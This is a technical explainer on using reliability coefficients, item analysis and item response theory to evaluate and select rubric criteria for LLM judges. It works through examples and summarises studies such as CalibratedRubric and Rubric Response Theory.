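KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, compares the variance of the total score with the sum of the criteria's variances. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and half of the responses meet each one. Each criterion then has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the ten variances add up to 2.5. If the criteria are unrelated, the total score also has a variance of 2.5, and KR-20 is 0. If responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, the total score varies more. If its variance is 5, KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/5) = 0.56.

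Cronbach's alpha replaces pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with the variance sᵢ² of each criterion's scores, so it also works for graded criteria. If every criterion has the same variance, it depends only on the number of criteria and their average correlation ρ̄:

alpha = Kρ̄ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ̄)

A rubric can have a high alpha because it has many criteria. Ten criteria with an average correlation of 0.1 have an alpha of 0.53, and thirty with the same average correlation have an alpha of 0.77.

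McDonald's omega allows some criteria to reflect the shared quality more strongly than others. It is calculated from the loadings λᵢ in the reflective model and the error variances ψᵢ. If three criteria have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the loadings sum to 1.8 and the error variances to 1.78, so omega is 1.8² / (1.8² + 1.78) = 0.65. Alpha for the same criteria is only 0.60, because alpha underestimates reliability when loadings differ. Some researchers calculate omega from repeated runs instead of criteria, but Zhu points out that omega then measures only the randomness in the judge's output.

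Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges rather than between criteria. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between judges and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if their verdicts were paired at random. Niu and colleagues note that alpha works with any number of raters, different types of scale and missing scores. Suppose two judges both accept six of ten responses, both reject two, and disagree on two. Dₒ is 2/10 = 0.2. Their 20 verdicts include 14 acceptances and 6 rejections, so Dₑ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.44 and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.44 = 0.55.

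Alpha can make agreement on a rare failure look worse than it is. If two judges both accept 96 of 100 responses and disagree on the other four, they agree 96% of the time, but alpha is −0.02. The verdicts vary so little that chance agreement would be just as high.

### What a low coefficient says about the judge

A developer can easily calculate KR-20 or Cronbach's alpha from one judge's verdicts, and may take a low value as a sign of a poor judge. Zhu tested this interpretation on 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. Zhu built every answer from a random subset of the facts and replaced some of the missing ones with similar but incorrect sentences, so the correct verdict on every fact was known.

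Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and gave usable verdicts on 180 of them. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have had almost the same "reliability" as this one, which got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was low because the facts in an answer were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.098.

The near-perfect match was partly luck. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's error rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The real judge's errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which made its verdicts more consistent and raised the coefficient again. Halo is one way that errors can increase internal consistency.

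Zhu then simulated judges with different error rates on sets of responses with different ranges of quality. At a spread of 0, every response had a 50% chance of containing each fact. At a spread of 0.8, the chance ranged from 10% for the weakest responses to 90% for the strongest.

| Spread of responses | KR-20, no errors | KR-20, 4.72% errors | KR-20, 10% errors | KR-20, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
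| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

At the real judge's error rate, changing only the set of responses raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate on varied responses had about the same KR-20 as a judge with a 10% error rate on more similar responses.

Zhu recommends calculating each coefficient on gold labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. If both results are low, the criteria or the choice of responses is enough to explain them, and a better judge may not raise the coefficient. The same check works for statistics about pass marks. At a pass mark of five facts, the judge's decisions were right 92.8% of the time, but an established index of dependability was only 0.60. The index was 0.54 on the gold labels, so it wasn't measuring the judge's accuracy.

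A judge can produce similar values and still make errors, as the 4.72% error rate shows. Zhu therefore also reports how often the judge accepted a missing fact (10.4%) and rejected one that was present (0.1%). Five of the 130 checklist entries caused 25 of the 85 errors, which gives a developer specific criteria to rewrite. The real error rate may be higher, since 30 answers had no usable verdicts, and Zhu tested only one judge on artificial answers. But the main argument doesn't depend on which judge was tested, because data from a single judge and prompt contain no variation that would separate the judge's effect from that of the responses.

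Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, draw a stronger conclusion from a reliability coefficient. They gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. A statistical model treated the versions as four questions about the same underlying quality θ and estimated that quality for each response. They then calculated

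ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + average uncertainty of θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the estimated quality of a response, and its uncertainty is a variance. They consider values of ρ above 0.7 acceptable, and write that a model with a low ρ "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". They compare judges with people only after the judges pass this test and a separate test of sensitivity to the prompt.

Zhu objects that ρ also depends on how much the responses differ. Varying the prompt, which Zhu's experiment did not do, shows how sensitive a judge is to wording but doesn't remove this dependence.

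Choi and colleagues' results support Zhu's objection. On one set of chatbot replies, all seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 for understandability, but between 0.79 and 0.86 for coherence. It is unlikely that all seven can judge coherence but not understandability. Understandability was a yes-or-no criterion, and the scores may have been low because most of the replies were understandable. The scale also mattered. For naturalness, GPT-4o scored 0.57 with three levels and 0.95 with five, so by the 0.7 rule the same model would be unfit with one scale and excellent with the other.

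The coefficient is more informative when different judges score the same responses on the same scale. On one set of replies scored for helpfulness, for example, the coefficient was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini. The responses can't explain that gap, but correlated errors could make a less accurate judge look more reliable. A developer who gets a value below 0.7 should check the spread of the gold scores and the number of scale levels before replacing the judge, and should choose between judges by their error rates on the gold labels.

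## Item analysis: which criteria separate good responses from bad

In item analysis, a developer uses the pilot verdicts to check how many responses meet each criterion and whether those responses also do well on the rest of the rubric. The results are easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because a poor result can come from a badly written criterion, a judge that misapplies it, or a good criterion that covers something the others leave out.

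### Eight responses and five criteria

Suppose a judge applies five yes-or-no criteria to eight responses to health questions. In this invented table, 1 means the response meets the criterion.

| Criterion | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | R7 | R8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Says when to seek urgent care | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Names the warning signs that call for urgent care | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
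| C. Asks for missing information | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D. Gives no dangerous dose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E. Ends with a general disclaimer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The *pass rate* is the share of responses that meet a criterion. Test developers call it difficulty, although a higher value means an easier question. Five of the eight responses meet criterion A, so its pass rate is 0.63.

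The *item-rest correlation* measures whether the responses that meet a criterion also meet more of the other criteria. For a yes-or-no criterion with pass rate p, it is

r = (M₁ − M₀) × √(p(1 − p)) / s

The rest score is the number of other criteria that a response meets. M₁ is the average rest score of the responses that meet the criterion, M₀ is the average for those that don't, and s is the standard deviation of all the rest scores. For A:

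1. Subtracting A's own verdict from each total gives rest scores of 3, 3, 2, 4, 2, 2, 3 and 2.
2. The five responses that meet A average 2.80 and the other three average 2.33, a difference of 0.47.
3. √(p(1 − p)) is 0.48 and s is 0.70, so the correlation is 0.47 × 0.48 / 0.70 = 0.32.

The last column below gives KR-20, the coefficient of internal consistency for yes-or-no criteria, after removing one criterion. With all five criteria, KR-20 is −0.04.

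| Criterion | Pass rate | Item-rest correlation | KR-20 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Urgent care | 0.63 | 0.32 | −0.69 |
| B. Warning signs | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.86 |
| C. Missing information | 0.63 | 0.32 | −0.69 |
| D. No dangerous dose | 1.00 | undefined | −0.04 |
| E. Disclaimer | 0.50 | −0.63 | 0.67 |

Some test developers correlate each question with the full total instead of the rest score. This is misleading in a short rubric because the criterion is part of the total, which would raise C's correlation from 0.32 to 0.73. Boateng and colleagues prefer the rest score for this reason.

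The correlation also depends on which other criteria are in the rubric, as Revelle and Garner point out. E lowers the rest scores of the better responses, which makes the other criteria look weaker than they are. Without E, A's correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.79, B's from 0.38 to 0.60 and C's from 0.32 to 0.38. A developer should therefore deal with the worst criterion first and recalculate the correlations before judging the others.

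### Diagnosing a negative correlation

Responses with a disclaimer meet an average of 2 other criteria, compared with 3.5 for responses without one, so the disclaimer criterion has negative discrimination. Boateng and colleagues advise developers to re-examine and modify questions like this. Deleting the criterion immediately would hide the cause of the negative discrimination.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show why a negative value is suspicious in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. If every question measures the same ability, and more of that ability always makes a correct answer more likely, no question can have a negative correlation with the total. A negative value therefore means the question is faulty, the test measures more than one ability, or the sample is too small. The researchers used a related statistic, each question's average correlation with the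 other questions, to pick 50 suspicious questions from each of nine AI benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, experts found flaws in 84% of the 50 questions.

One flawed prompt from a safety benchmark asked for a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company, using "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds, so they avoided the harmful stereotype and scored better than models that understood the request.

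For the disclaimer criterion, there are at least three explanations to check:

- **Reversed scoring.** The author may have meant the disclaimer as a fault. Reversing E's verdicts raises KR-20 from −0.04 to 0.75, which is more than deleting E achieves. But every response would then earn a point for leaving the disclaimer out, and only the definition of the construct can justify that.
- **Judge error.** Suppose the first three responses do end with a disclaimer and the judge overlooked it. With correct verdicts, E's correlation would be −0.08 instead of −0.63.
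- **A different construct.** Responses 6, 7 and 8 have a disclaimer but no advice about urgent care, so the disclaimer may be a stock sentence that weaker responses use in place of specific advice. If the developer's legal department requires one anyway, E can stay as a separate check outside the quality score.

Item statistics are good for finding suspicious items but can't establish which of these explanations is correct. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) tested dozens of statistics on benchmarks whose flawed questions were already known. On three AI benchmarks, the item-rest correlation ranked a random flawed question as more suspicious than a random sound one 79 to 87% of the time. The change in alpha after deleting the question did about as well, at 80 to 87%. A measure that ignores the direction of a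 question's association with the rest score reached only 55 to 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

Hardy and colleagues describe their statistic as a way to decide which questions a person should read first. They warn that it may flag too many questions if a test deliberately measures several things, and suggest applying it within each topic. The same caution applies to a formative rubric.

### Criteria that every response meets

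All eight responses meet D, so it adds one point to every total and can't affect the ranking. Its correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the standard deviation of D's verdicts, which is zero.

Several training systems automatically delete criteria that do little to separate responses. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a research agent on rubrics that change during training. After each round, the system removes criteria on which all the sampled responses score the same, and keeps those whose scores have the highest standard deviations. *RubricEM* (2026) similarly drops the criteria with the lowest variance when a list gets too long. This makes sense for training, since the model can't learn anything in that round from a criterion that every response meets. Both systems also have a set of criteria that they never delete.

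Variance is a poor guide to quality, however, because it doesn't show whether better responses score higher. In the table above, a system that kept the two criteria with the highest variance, B and E, would keep the disclaimer and lose the check for dangerous doses. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second test. It trains search agents on questions with known answers, and admits a criterion only if its scores vary enough and correlate with the correctness of the final answer. The second test compares the criterion with a standard outside the rubric, so it would still work if most of the rubric were bad. Health advice rarely has an answer key, but physicians' overall ratings could be used instead.

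Like the herbal steam criterion in the HealthBench rubric, D may have to stay for safety even though it has no variance, because a new version of the chatbot may start giving dangerous doses. Eight passes are also weak evidence of safety. If 31% of all responses contained a dangerous dose, a sample of eight would still contain none about 5% of the time. With 300 passes in a row, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of dangerous doses.

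The perfect pass rate may even come from a judge that never detects dangerous doses. The pilot can't rule this out if all its responses are safe, so the developer has to add some with dangerous doses. If the judge flags all 30 of 30 such responses, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Once D has passed this test, it works better as a separate requirement than as one point among five.

Unanimous passes can also point to a faulty question. *BioEVAL (2026)*, a bioengineering benchmark, had 31 multiple-choice questions that all 21 tested models answered correctly. Experts audited 20 of these, along with the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly. After the audit, *BioEVAL* removed two questions and sent 19 back for revision.

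### Deleting criteria to raise the coefficient

A developer who wants a higher KR-20 could delete criteria one after another:

| Criteria left | KR-20 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | −0.04 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.67 |
| A, B, C | 0.75 |
| A, B | 0.87 |

The last rubric is the most reliable by the usual standards, but it is also the worst because it covers only urgent care. Deleting C removed the only criterion about requesting needed information, so the shorter rubric does not separate response 7, which includes such a request, from responses 6 and 8, which don't.

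The coefficient is high because A and B are almost the same criterion. Their correlation is 0.77. Every response that meets B also meets A, since it is hard to name the signs that call for urgent care without saying when to seek it. They differ only on response 5, which gives the advice without naming any signs. That difference may be worth a point, but a rubric with both criteria counts urgent care twice. Qian and colleagues' redundancy penalty would apply to this pair.

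Deletion statistics also depend on the order of the deletions. While D is in the rubric, removing C lowers KR-20 from 0.67 to 0.65. Once D is gone, removing C raises it from 0.75 to 0.87. The responses are the same in both cases, but KR-20 depends on the number of criteria, and D adds to that number without adding any variance.

Criteria can be valid and still correlate only weakly with each other. Revelle and Garner give an example from a survey of everyday activities. How often people sewed on buttons correlated 0.63 with their gender, and how often they changed fuses correlated −0.65, so both questions predicted gender well. But the two questions correlated only −0.11 with each other. Selecting questions for internal consistency might therefore remove one of them, even though a developer who wanted to predict gender would keep both.

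### Customary cut-offs and how many responses they need

Test developers often screen questions with fixed cut-offs, which vary by source. *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) and *Assessing Student Ability to Select an Algorithmic Paradigm* (2026) give cut-offs for university tests. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies a set of bands to scenarios scored by a language-model judge.

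| Source | Pass rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Boateng and colleagues | 0.4 to 0.6 for general-purpose scales | At least 0.30 with the rest score |
| *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* | 0.3 to 0.9 | At least 0.20 with the rest score, preferably 0.30 |
| *Assessing Student Ability to Select an Algorithmic Paradigm* | 0.2 to 0.8 | Above 0.20 with the total |
| *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* | None | With the rest score: 0.40 excellent, 0.30 good, 0.20 marginal |

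These are rules of thumb. The strictest range for pass rates would keep only B and E from the health rubric, even though E is the criterion with the negative correlation.

The two kinds of cut-off also conflict for rare failures. If rest scores follow a bell curve, a criterion that half of the responses pass can have a correlation of up to 0.80 with the rest score. The maximum falls to 0.47 at a pass rate of 95% and to 0.27 at 99%. A cut-off of 0.30 would therefore remove a criterion that 99% of responses pass, even if the responses that fail it are exactly the worst 1%.

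Eight responses can't support any of these cut-offs. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for a correlation.

| Correlation | Responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (A and C) | 8 | −0.49 to 0.84 |
| −0.63 (E) | 8 | −0.92 to 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 0.19 to 0.40 |

A criterion unrelated to the rest of the rubric would reach 0.30 nearly a quarter of the time with eight responses, but only about 0.1% of the time with 100. A hundred responses are therefore enough to identify most useless criteria, but not to separate a criterion at 0.25 from one at 0.35. The intervals assume independent responses, so they should be wider if several responses answer the same question. Choosing the criteria that did best in the pilot also favours those that did well by chance, which is one reason Revelle and Garner recommend validating the finished scale on an independent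 sample.

When the rows of the table are models, the sample is usually much smaller. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* calculated item-rest correlations for 30 scenarios from the scores of seven models. It rated 23 scenarios as excellent and called the design psychometrically sound. With seven models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.51 to 0.89, and about six of 30 unrelated scenarios would be rated excellent by chance. The 23 found are far more than that, so the scenarios as a group do tend to rank the models in the same order, but the rating of any single scenario is unreliable. For benchmark questions, Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because their method found more of the flawed questions as the number and variety of models increased.

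### Criteria that the judge misapplies

All the statistics so far use the judge's verdicts, so they can't distinguish a weak criterion from a good one that the judge applies badly. Grading errors can be the main problem. Truong and colleagues had people inspect 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About 30 were invalid, and 93% of those had grading faults. On one question, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

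Gold labels let a developer calculate two error rates for each criterion. The *false-accept rate* is the share of failing responses that the judge accepts, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of passing responses that it rejects. Suppose people label 100 responses for criterion C and find that 50 ask for missing information. The judge rejects five of these, so its false-reject rate is 10%. It accepts 20 of the other 50 because it counts "Is there anything else I can help with?" as a request for information, so its false-accept rate is 40%.

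If these errors are unrelated to the rest of the rubric, they weaken the item-rest correlation in a predictable way:

observed r = true r × (1 − a − b) × √(p(1 − p) / (p′(1 − p′)))

Here a and b are the false-accept and false-reject rates, p is the true pass rate and p′ is the pass rate according to the judge. The judge accepts 65 of the 100 responses, so a true correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40 × 0.50 × 1.05 = 0.21. A developer who drops criteria with correlations below 0.30 would delete C, although adding a sentence that tells the judge to ignore closing pleasantries might fix it.

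Halo can have the opposite effect and make a criterion look better than it is. Zhu's method of comparing results from gold labels with results from the judge's verdicts also works for the item-rest correlation. A correlation that is much lower with the judge's verdicts than with gold labels suggests random errors, and a much higher one suggests halo.

The error rates show which criteria to reread first. In Zhu's test with science questions, all 85 of the judge's errors came from 34 of the 130 checklist entries. In one case, the judge credited an answer about refrigerators with mentioning the expansion valve, which the answer never mentioned. The judge was wrong 14.4% of the time on entries that came first in their checklists, compared with 4.7% overall, so a criterion may look faulty partly because of its place in the prompt. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, a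 judge and human graders disagreed slightly more often about criteria on citations and on combining information, and less often about mandatory criteria than about optional ones.

A criterion that works well for human graders may still be hard for a language-model judge. Kılıç, Cüvitoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 73 short-answer questions in three subjects in *A comprehensive item pretesting study to develop an automated short-answer grading platform*. They used human scores to calculate each question's discrimination, which is how well it separates strong students from weak ones. They then measured how well Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with experts when it graded new answers, using a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. The correlation between discrimination and kappa was 0.68 in history, 0.16 in science and 0.07 in Turkish, though these figures are imprecise because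 each subject had only about 25 questions. A developer needs both measures, as two of the Turkish questions show. One had almost no discrimination, at 0.04, but a kappa of 0.94. The other discriminated well, at 0.36, but had a kappa of only 0.46.

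## Choosing criteria with item response theory

Item analysis gives each criterion one pass rate and one correlation for the whole pilot. These figures may not reveal that a criterion separates good responses from excellent ones but can't tell weak responses apart. Item response theory describes how a criterion performs at each level of quality, so a developer can choose criteria that work at the levels where the rubric has to distinguish between responses.

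### Two criteria on one quality scale

The two-parameter model gives the probability that a response of quality θ meets a yes-or-no criterion:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Quality usually has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, so harder criteria have a higher b. The discrimination a is how sharply that chance rises with quality around b. If every criterion has the same discrimination, the model becomes the one-parameter, or Rasch, model. Choi and colleagues used item response theory to diagnose judges, with prompt wordings in place of criteria.

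*Item information* is how much one verdict helps to locate a response on the quality scale:

information = a²P(1 − P)

Suppose the criterion "says when to seek urgent care" has a = 1 and b = 0, and the criterion "names the warning signs" has a = 2 and b = 1.

| Quality θ | Urgent care: chance of passing | Urgent care: information | Warning signs: chance of passing | Warning signs: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
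| −1 | 27% | 0.20 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 50% | 1.00 |

The best criterion depends on which responses the developer has to tell apart. Among good responses, the criterion about warning signs is five times as informative as the one about urgent care. Nearly all weak responses omit the warning signs, so the criterion about urgent care is more useful below a quality of about −0.33.

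If the criteria are independent at a given level of quality, the standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of their information. Ten criteria like the one about warning signs give a standard error of 0.32 at θ = 1 but 1.19 at θ = −1. Ten criteria like the one about urgent care give a standard error of 0.71 at both values of θ.

### Why unanimous judges are too strict a test

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to choose criteria for comparing AI systems on finance, health, legal and general tasks. The method starts with a pool of draft criteria, removes those on which judges disagree too often, and selects the most informative of the rest.

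It replaces a stricter rule from an earlier financial benchmark, which kept a criterion only if all judges agreed on every system's answer. Suppose K judges make independent errors at a rate ε. They agree on one answer if all are right or all are wrong, so the chance that they agree on the answers of M systems is

((1 − ε)ᴷ + εᴷ)ᴹ

With three judges, a 5% error rate and ten systems, this is 0.8575¹⁰, or 21%. The rule would discard 79% of a set of equally clear criteria. With 20 systems it would discard 95%. Discrimination doesn't appear in the formula, so the rule discards the most useful criteria as often as the least useful ones.

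Real verdicts show the same pattern. On 843 financial criteria, the share with unanimous verdicts fell from 80% with one system to 27% with ten. The share that also separated at least two systems peaked at 22% with four systems and fell to 16% with twelve. Under this rule, adding systems mainly creates more chances to reject a criterion, even though it should provide better evidence about it.

CalibratedRubric instead estimates how often the judges agree:

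agreement score = (1 + answers with full agreement) / (2 + all answers)

If the judges agree on 18 of 20 answers, the score is 19/22 = 0.86. This passes the strictest threshold in the study, 0.80, while the unanimity rule would reject the criterion. Adding 1 to the agreements and 2 to the answers corresponds to a uniform prior and pulls the score toward 0.5 when there are few answers, so two agreements out of two give only 0.75. With ten answers, a criterion needs nine agreements to pass the 0.80 threshold. A criterion with the 5% error rate above would then pass 57% of the time, compared with 21% under the unanimity rule.

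On legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised the judges' agreement with people from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. Some of that rise comes from removing the criteria that are hard to judge, and the judges don't improve on any single criterion. The agreement score also correlated only weakly (0.13) with how well legal criteria matched the human labels. Judges can make the same error, and here they accepted 56 to 63% of the time while people accepted 47%. The filter also needs at least three judges.

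### Selecting 49 criteria instead of 131

A simple way to use information is to average each criterion's information over the range of quality and keep the highest averages. This can produce a rubric full of hard criteria that all separate the same few responses. CalibratedRubric adds criteria one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases

U = average over θ of log(1 + total information at θ)

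The logarithm makes extra information worth less where the rubric already has plenty. Suppose half of the responses have a quality of −1 and half have a quality of 1. The criterion about warning signs comes first and raises U by 0.38. A second criterion with the same parameters would add 0.23. An easier one, with a = 1.8 and b = −1, has lower average information but would add 0.30 because it separates the weak responses, so the greedy method picks it. If the model holds, this method reaches at least 63% of the highest possible U for the same number of criteria.

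Chen and colleagues tested greedy selection on six sets of verdicts with 254 to 2,142 criteria each. They repeatedly split the criteria in half, selected from one half and compared the resulting ranking with a ranking from the other half. Greedy selection beat random selection on all six. On financial tasks that ask for a decision, it needed 49 criteria to reach a rank correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131. On financial tasks that involve reasoning from evidence, it needed 28, while random selection needed 51.

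The logarithm improved the average rank correlation by less than 0.01 compared with keeping the highest averages, and the improvement was statistically clear only on the two financial sets.

The data also gave little support for estimating a separate discrimination for each criterion. On five of the six sets, the one-parameter model did better on two standard measures of fit. The two measures gave conflicting results on the legal set, which was also the only set whose rows were individual responses (1,314 of them) rather than a few systems. When all criteria have the same discrimination, selecting by information mostly means choosing those that about half of the systems meet. A developer might get much of the benefit by choosing criteria with pass rates near 50%, but the study did not test that rule.

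The small number of systems limits the other conclusions too. The financial sets had 15 systems, and three of the other sets had only six. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two-parameter model is hard to estimate with about ten systems, and they use priors to prevent extreme estimates. With six systems, their target correlation of 0.94 allows only one pair of neighbouring systems to swap places. After accounting for uncertainty, they could sort the 15 systems into four to six tiers, but the six systems into only one or two. The model also fitted worst on the decision tasks that produced the 49-to-131 result.

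A shorter rubric that reproduces a longer one's ranking can also reproduce its mistakes. CalibratedRubric also varies its scoring rules by task type, such as giving actionable advice five times the weight in decision tasks. The resulting ranking of systems correlated at 0.88 with a human ranking, the same as the ranking from plain yes-or-no scoring.

Safety checks that every pilot response passes have zero information, so the method drops them unless the developer keeps them separate before running the selection. The developer also needs to look for criteria with negative discrimination, such as the disclaimer in the health rubric. The fitting procedure forces every discrimination parameter a to be positive, so it can give such a criterion a small positive value without any warning. Checking the item-rest correlation before fitting should reveal the problem.

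### Predicting a criterion's parameters from its text

A prompt-specific criterion rarely applies to enough responses to estimate a and b. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, try to predict them from the wording. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), provides rewards for training a language model:

1. A small neural network reads numerical representations of the prompt and the criterion, and predicts a and b.
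2. The model in training writes eight responses to the prompt, and a judge gives verdicts on the criteria.
3. RRT finds the quality θ that best explains each response's verdicts, given a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and uses it as the reward.
4. The new verdicts update the network, because criteria become easier as the model improves.

The usual reward is the share of points that a response earns. Suppose two criteria have equal points and a = 1, with difficulties of 0 and 1. A response that meets only one of them gets 0.5, whichever one it is. RRT gives about 0.30 for meeting only the harder criterion and 0.25 for meeting only the easier one. These scores differ because RRT uses a curve based on the normal distribution; with the logistic curve above, they would be equal. Rewarding the harder criterion more makes sense if both criteria reflect one quality, but less sense for a formative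 rubric whose easier criterion is telling the patient to call an ambulance. Yazdani and colleagues limit the method to criteria that responses are more likely to meet as one shared quality rises.

When Qwen3.5-4B was trained on four sets of prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, RRT raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over the same training method with ordinary rubric points. On medical and science prompts, the gains were 2.8 to 5.6 points for the hard and very hard criteria. Responses were also shorter. But with two other models, the average differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the 1.7 points may be due to chance.

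The text predicts difficulty only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 between predicted difficulty and the observed failure rate. Still, training with predicted parameters beat training with pass rates from small groups of responses by 1.0 to 1.2 points. Those pass rates contain little detail because 52 to 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every response in a group.

Discrimination seems harder to predict than difficulty. When Yazdani and colleagues predicted held-out verdicts, using a separate discrimination for each criterion raised the area under the ROC curve only from 79.4% to 79.5%. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 42 language models on reading questions and found that they could not reliably predict discrimination from the text. Item-rest correlations calculated from the models' own answers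 worked better, but their rank correlation with values from real students was only 0.23. A developer can use predicted difficulties as rough starting estimates, but predicted discriminations are poor grounds for deleting a criterion.

### Judging half of the criteria

Adaptive tests for people choose each question based on the answers so far. RRT can do the same with criteria. It picks the criterion that gives the most information, summed over the eight responses at their current quality estimates. It then has the judge apply that criterion, updates the estimates and picks again. The table shows the average share of available points after training, across the four sets of prompts. All the RRT rows use a network that stayed fixed during training.

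| Reward | Criteria judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric points | All | 73.8% |
| Rubric points | Random half | 71.4% |
| RRT | All | 75.2% |
| RRT | 80%, chosen adaptively | 74.9% |
| RRT | Half, chosen adaptively | 73.9% |
| RRT | Random half | 73.2% |

With half of the criteria, adaptive RRT matched ordinary training on the full rubric, but it lost nearly all of its advantage. Choosing criteria by information instead of at random added 0.7 points, again with one training run per row. On medical and science prompts, using fewer criteria cut judge requests by 49% and total time per training step by 24 to 29%.

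Savings were smaller when the rewards had to stay close to those from the full rubric. At a required correlation of 0.95, random selection could skip 10% of the criteria and adaptive selection 21%. A fixed order, based on each criterion's information at average quality, could skip 19%. For many developers, a fixed order would be simpler than adaptive selection and nearly as good.

A criterion's information does not measure its relevance to the prompt. *Health-SCORE* (2026) selects criteria for each medical question by having a model rate their relevance on a five-point scale. Rubric designers could check relevance first, then use information to choose among the criteria that pass.

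### Comparing judgments across prompts

A judge that compares responses to the same prompt can detect small differences, but its scores have no common scale. The best response to one prompt may be worse than the weakest response to another. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, solve this for search results by asking the same five yes-or-no questions about every document:

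| Question about the document | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Is its topic related to the query? | 1.17 | −2.57 |
| Does it contain specific, useful information? | 1.05 | −2.00 |
| Does it discuss the particular thing named in the query? | 0.94 | −0.25 |
| Does it directly answer the main question? | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| Does it treat the topic in depth? | 0.69 | 4.12 |

A judge first compares the documents for one query, and a statistical model turns its preferences into scores. The method then converts each score to the common scale:

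θ = τ × score + α

For each query, the method chooses a stretch τ and shift α to fit the judge's answers to the five questions. Suppose two documents from different queries both have an original score of 2, and τ is 1 for both queries. If α is −1 for the first query and −4 for the second, the documents have θ values of 1 and −2, which give them 58% and 4% chances of directly answering the question.

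Schmidt and colleagues checked the result against 7,080 grades from 46 people. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. Giving every query's scores the same average and spread made them worse, probably because some queries have better documents than others. On an older set of official grades, the improvement was smaller, at 0.03 for one year and 0.05 for the next, and the 0.03 could be chance. The 46 people also answered questions modelled on the judge's criteria, which may have helped the method.

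On the older set, the five questions gave the most item information about documents of lower quality than the top ten, even though the top ten are the ones a search engine most needs to rank. Dropping the question about useful information raised the rubric's efficiency for the top ten from 0.41 to 0.45, where 1 would mean that the rubric is most precise at their level of quality. This calculation needed no human grades.

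The same idea could help with prompt-specific rubrics, which otherwise have no criteria in common. A developer could add a few general criteria to every rubric and use them to link the prompts. Schmidt and colleagues suggest extending their method to chatbot comparisons but have not tested this.

### Near-duplicates, mixed qualities and halo

All these methods assume that a single quality explains the verdicts. If eight criteria cover accuracy and two cover tone, θ will mostly represent accuracy. The tone criteria will have low discrimination, so selecting criteria by information will drop them. The developer should therefore check how many qualities the criteria measure and select criteria for each one separately. Chen and colleagues left a formal test of this assumption for later work.

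The model also assumes independence given quality, which means that among equally good responses, meeting one criterion doesn't make meeting another more likely. The Q₃ statistic tests this by subtracting the model's predictions from the verdicts on two criteria and correlating the remainders. Schmidt and colleagues found that the average correlation among their five questions fell from 0.60 to 0.12 after this subtraction. They consider the assumption met, but three of the ten pairs were still above the usual warning level of 0.2. On another set of documents, two pairs were above that level, topic with usefulness and direct answer with depth.

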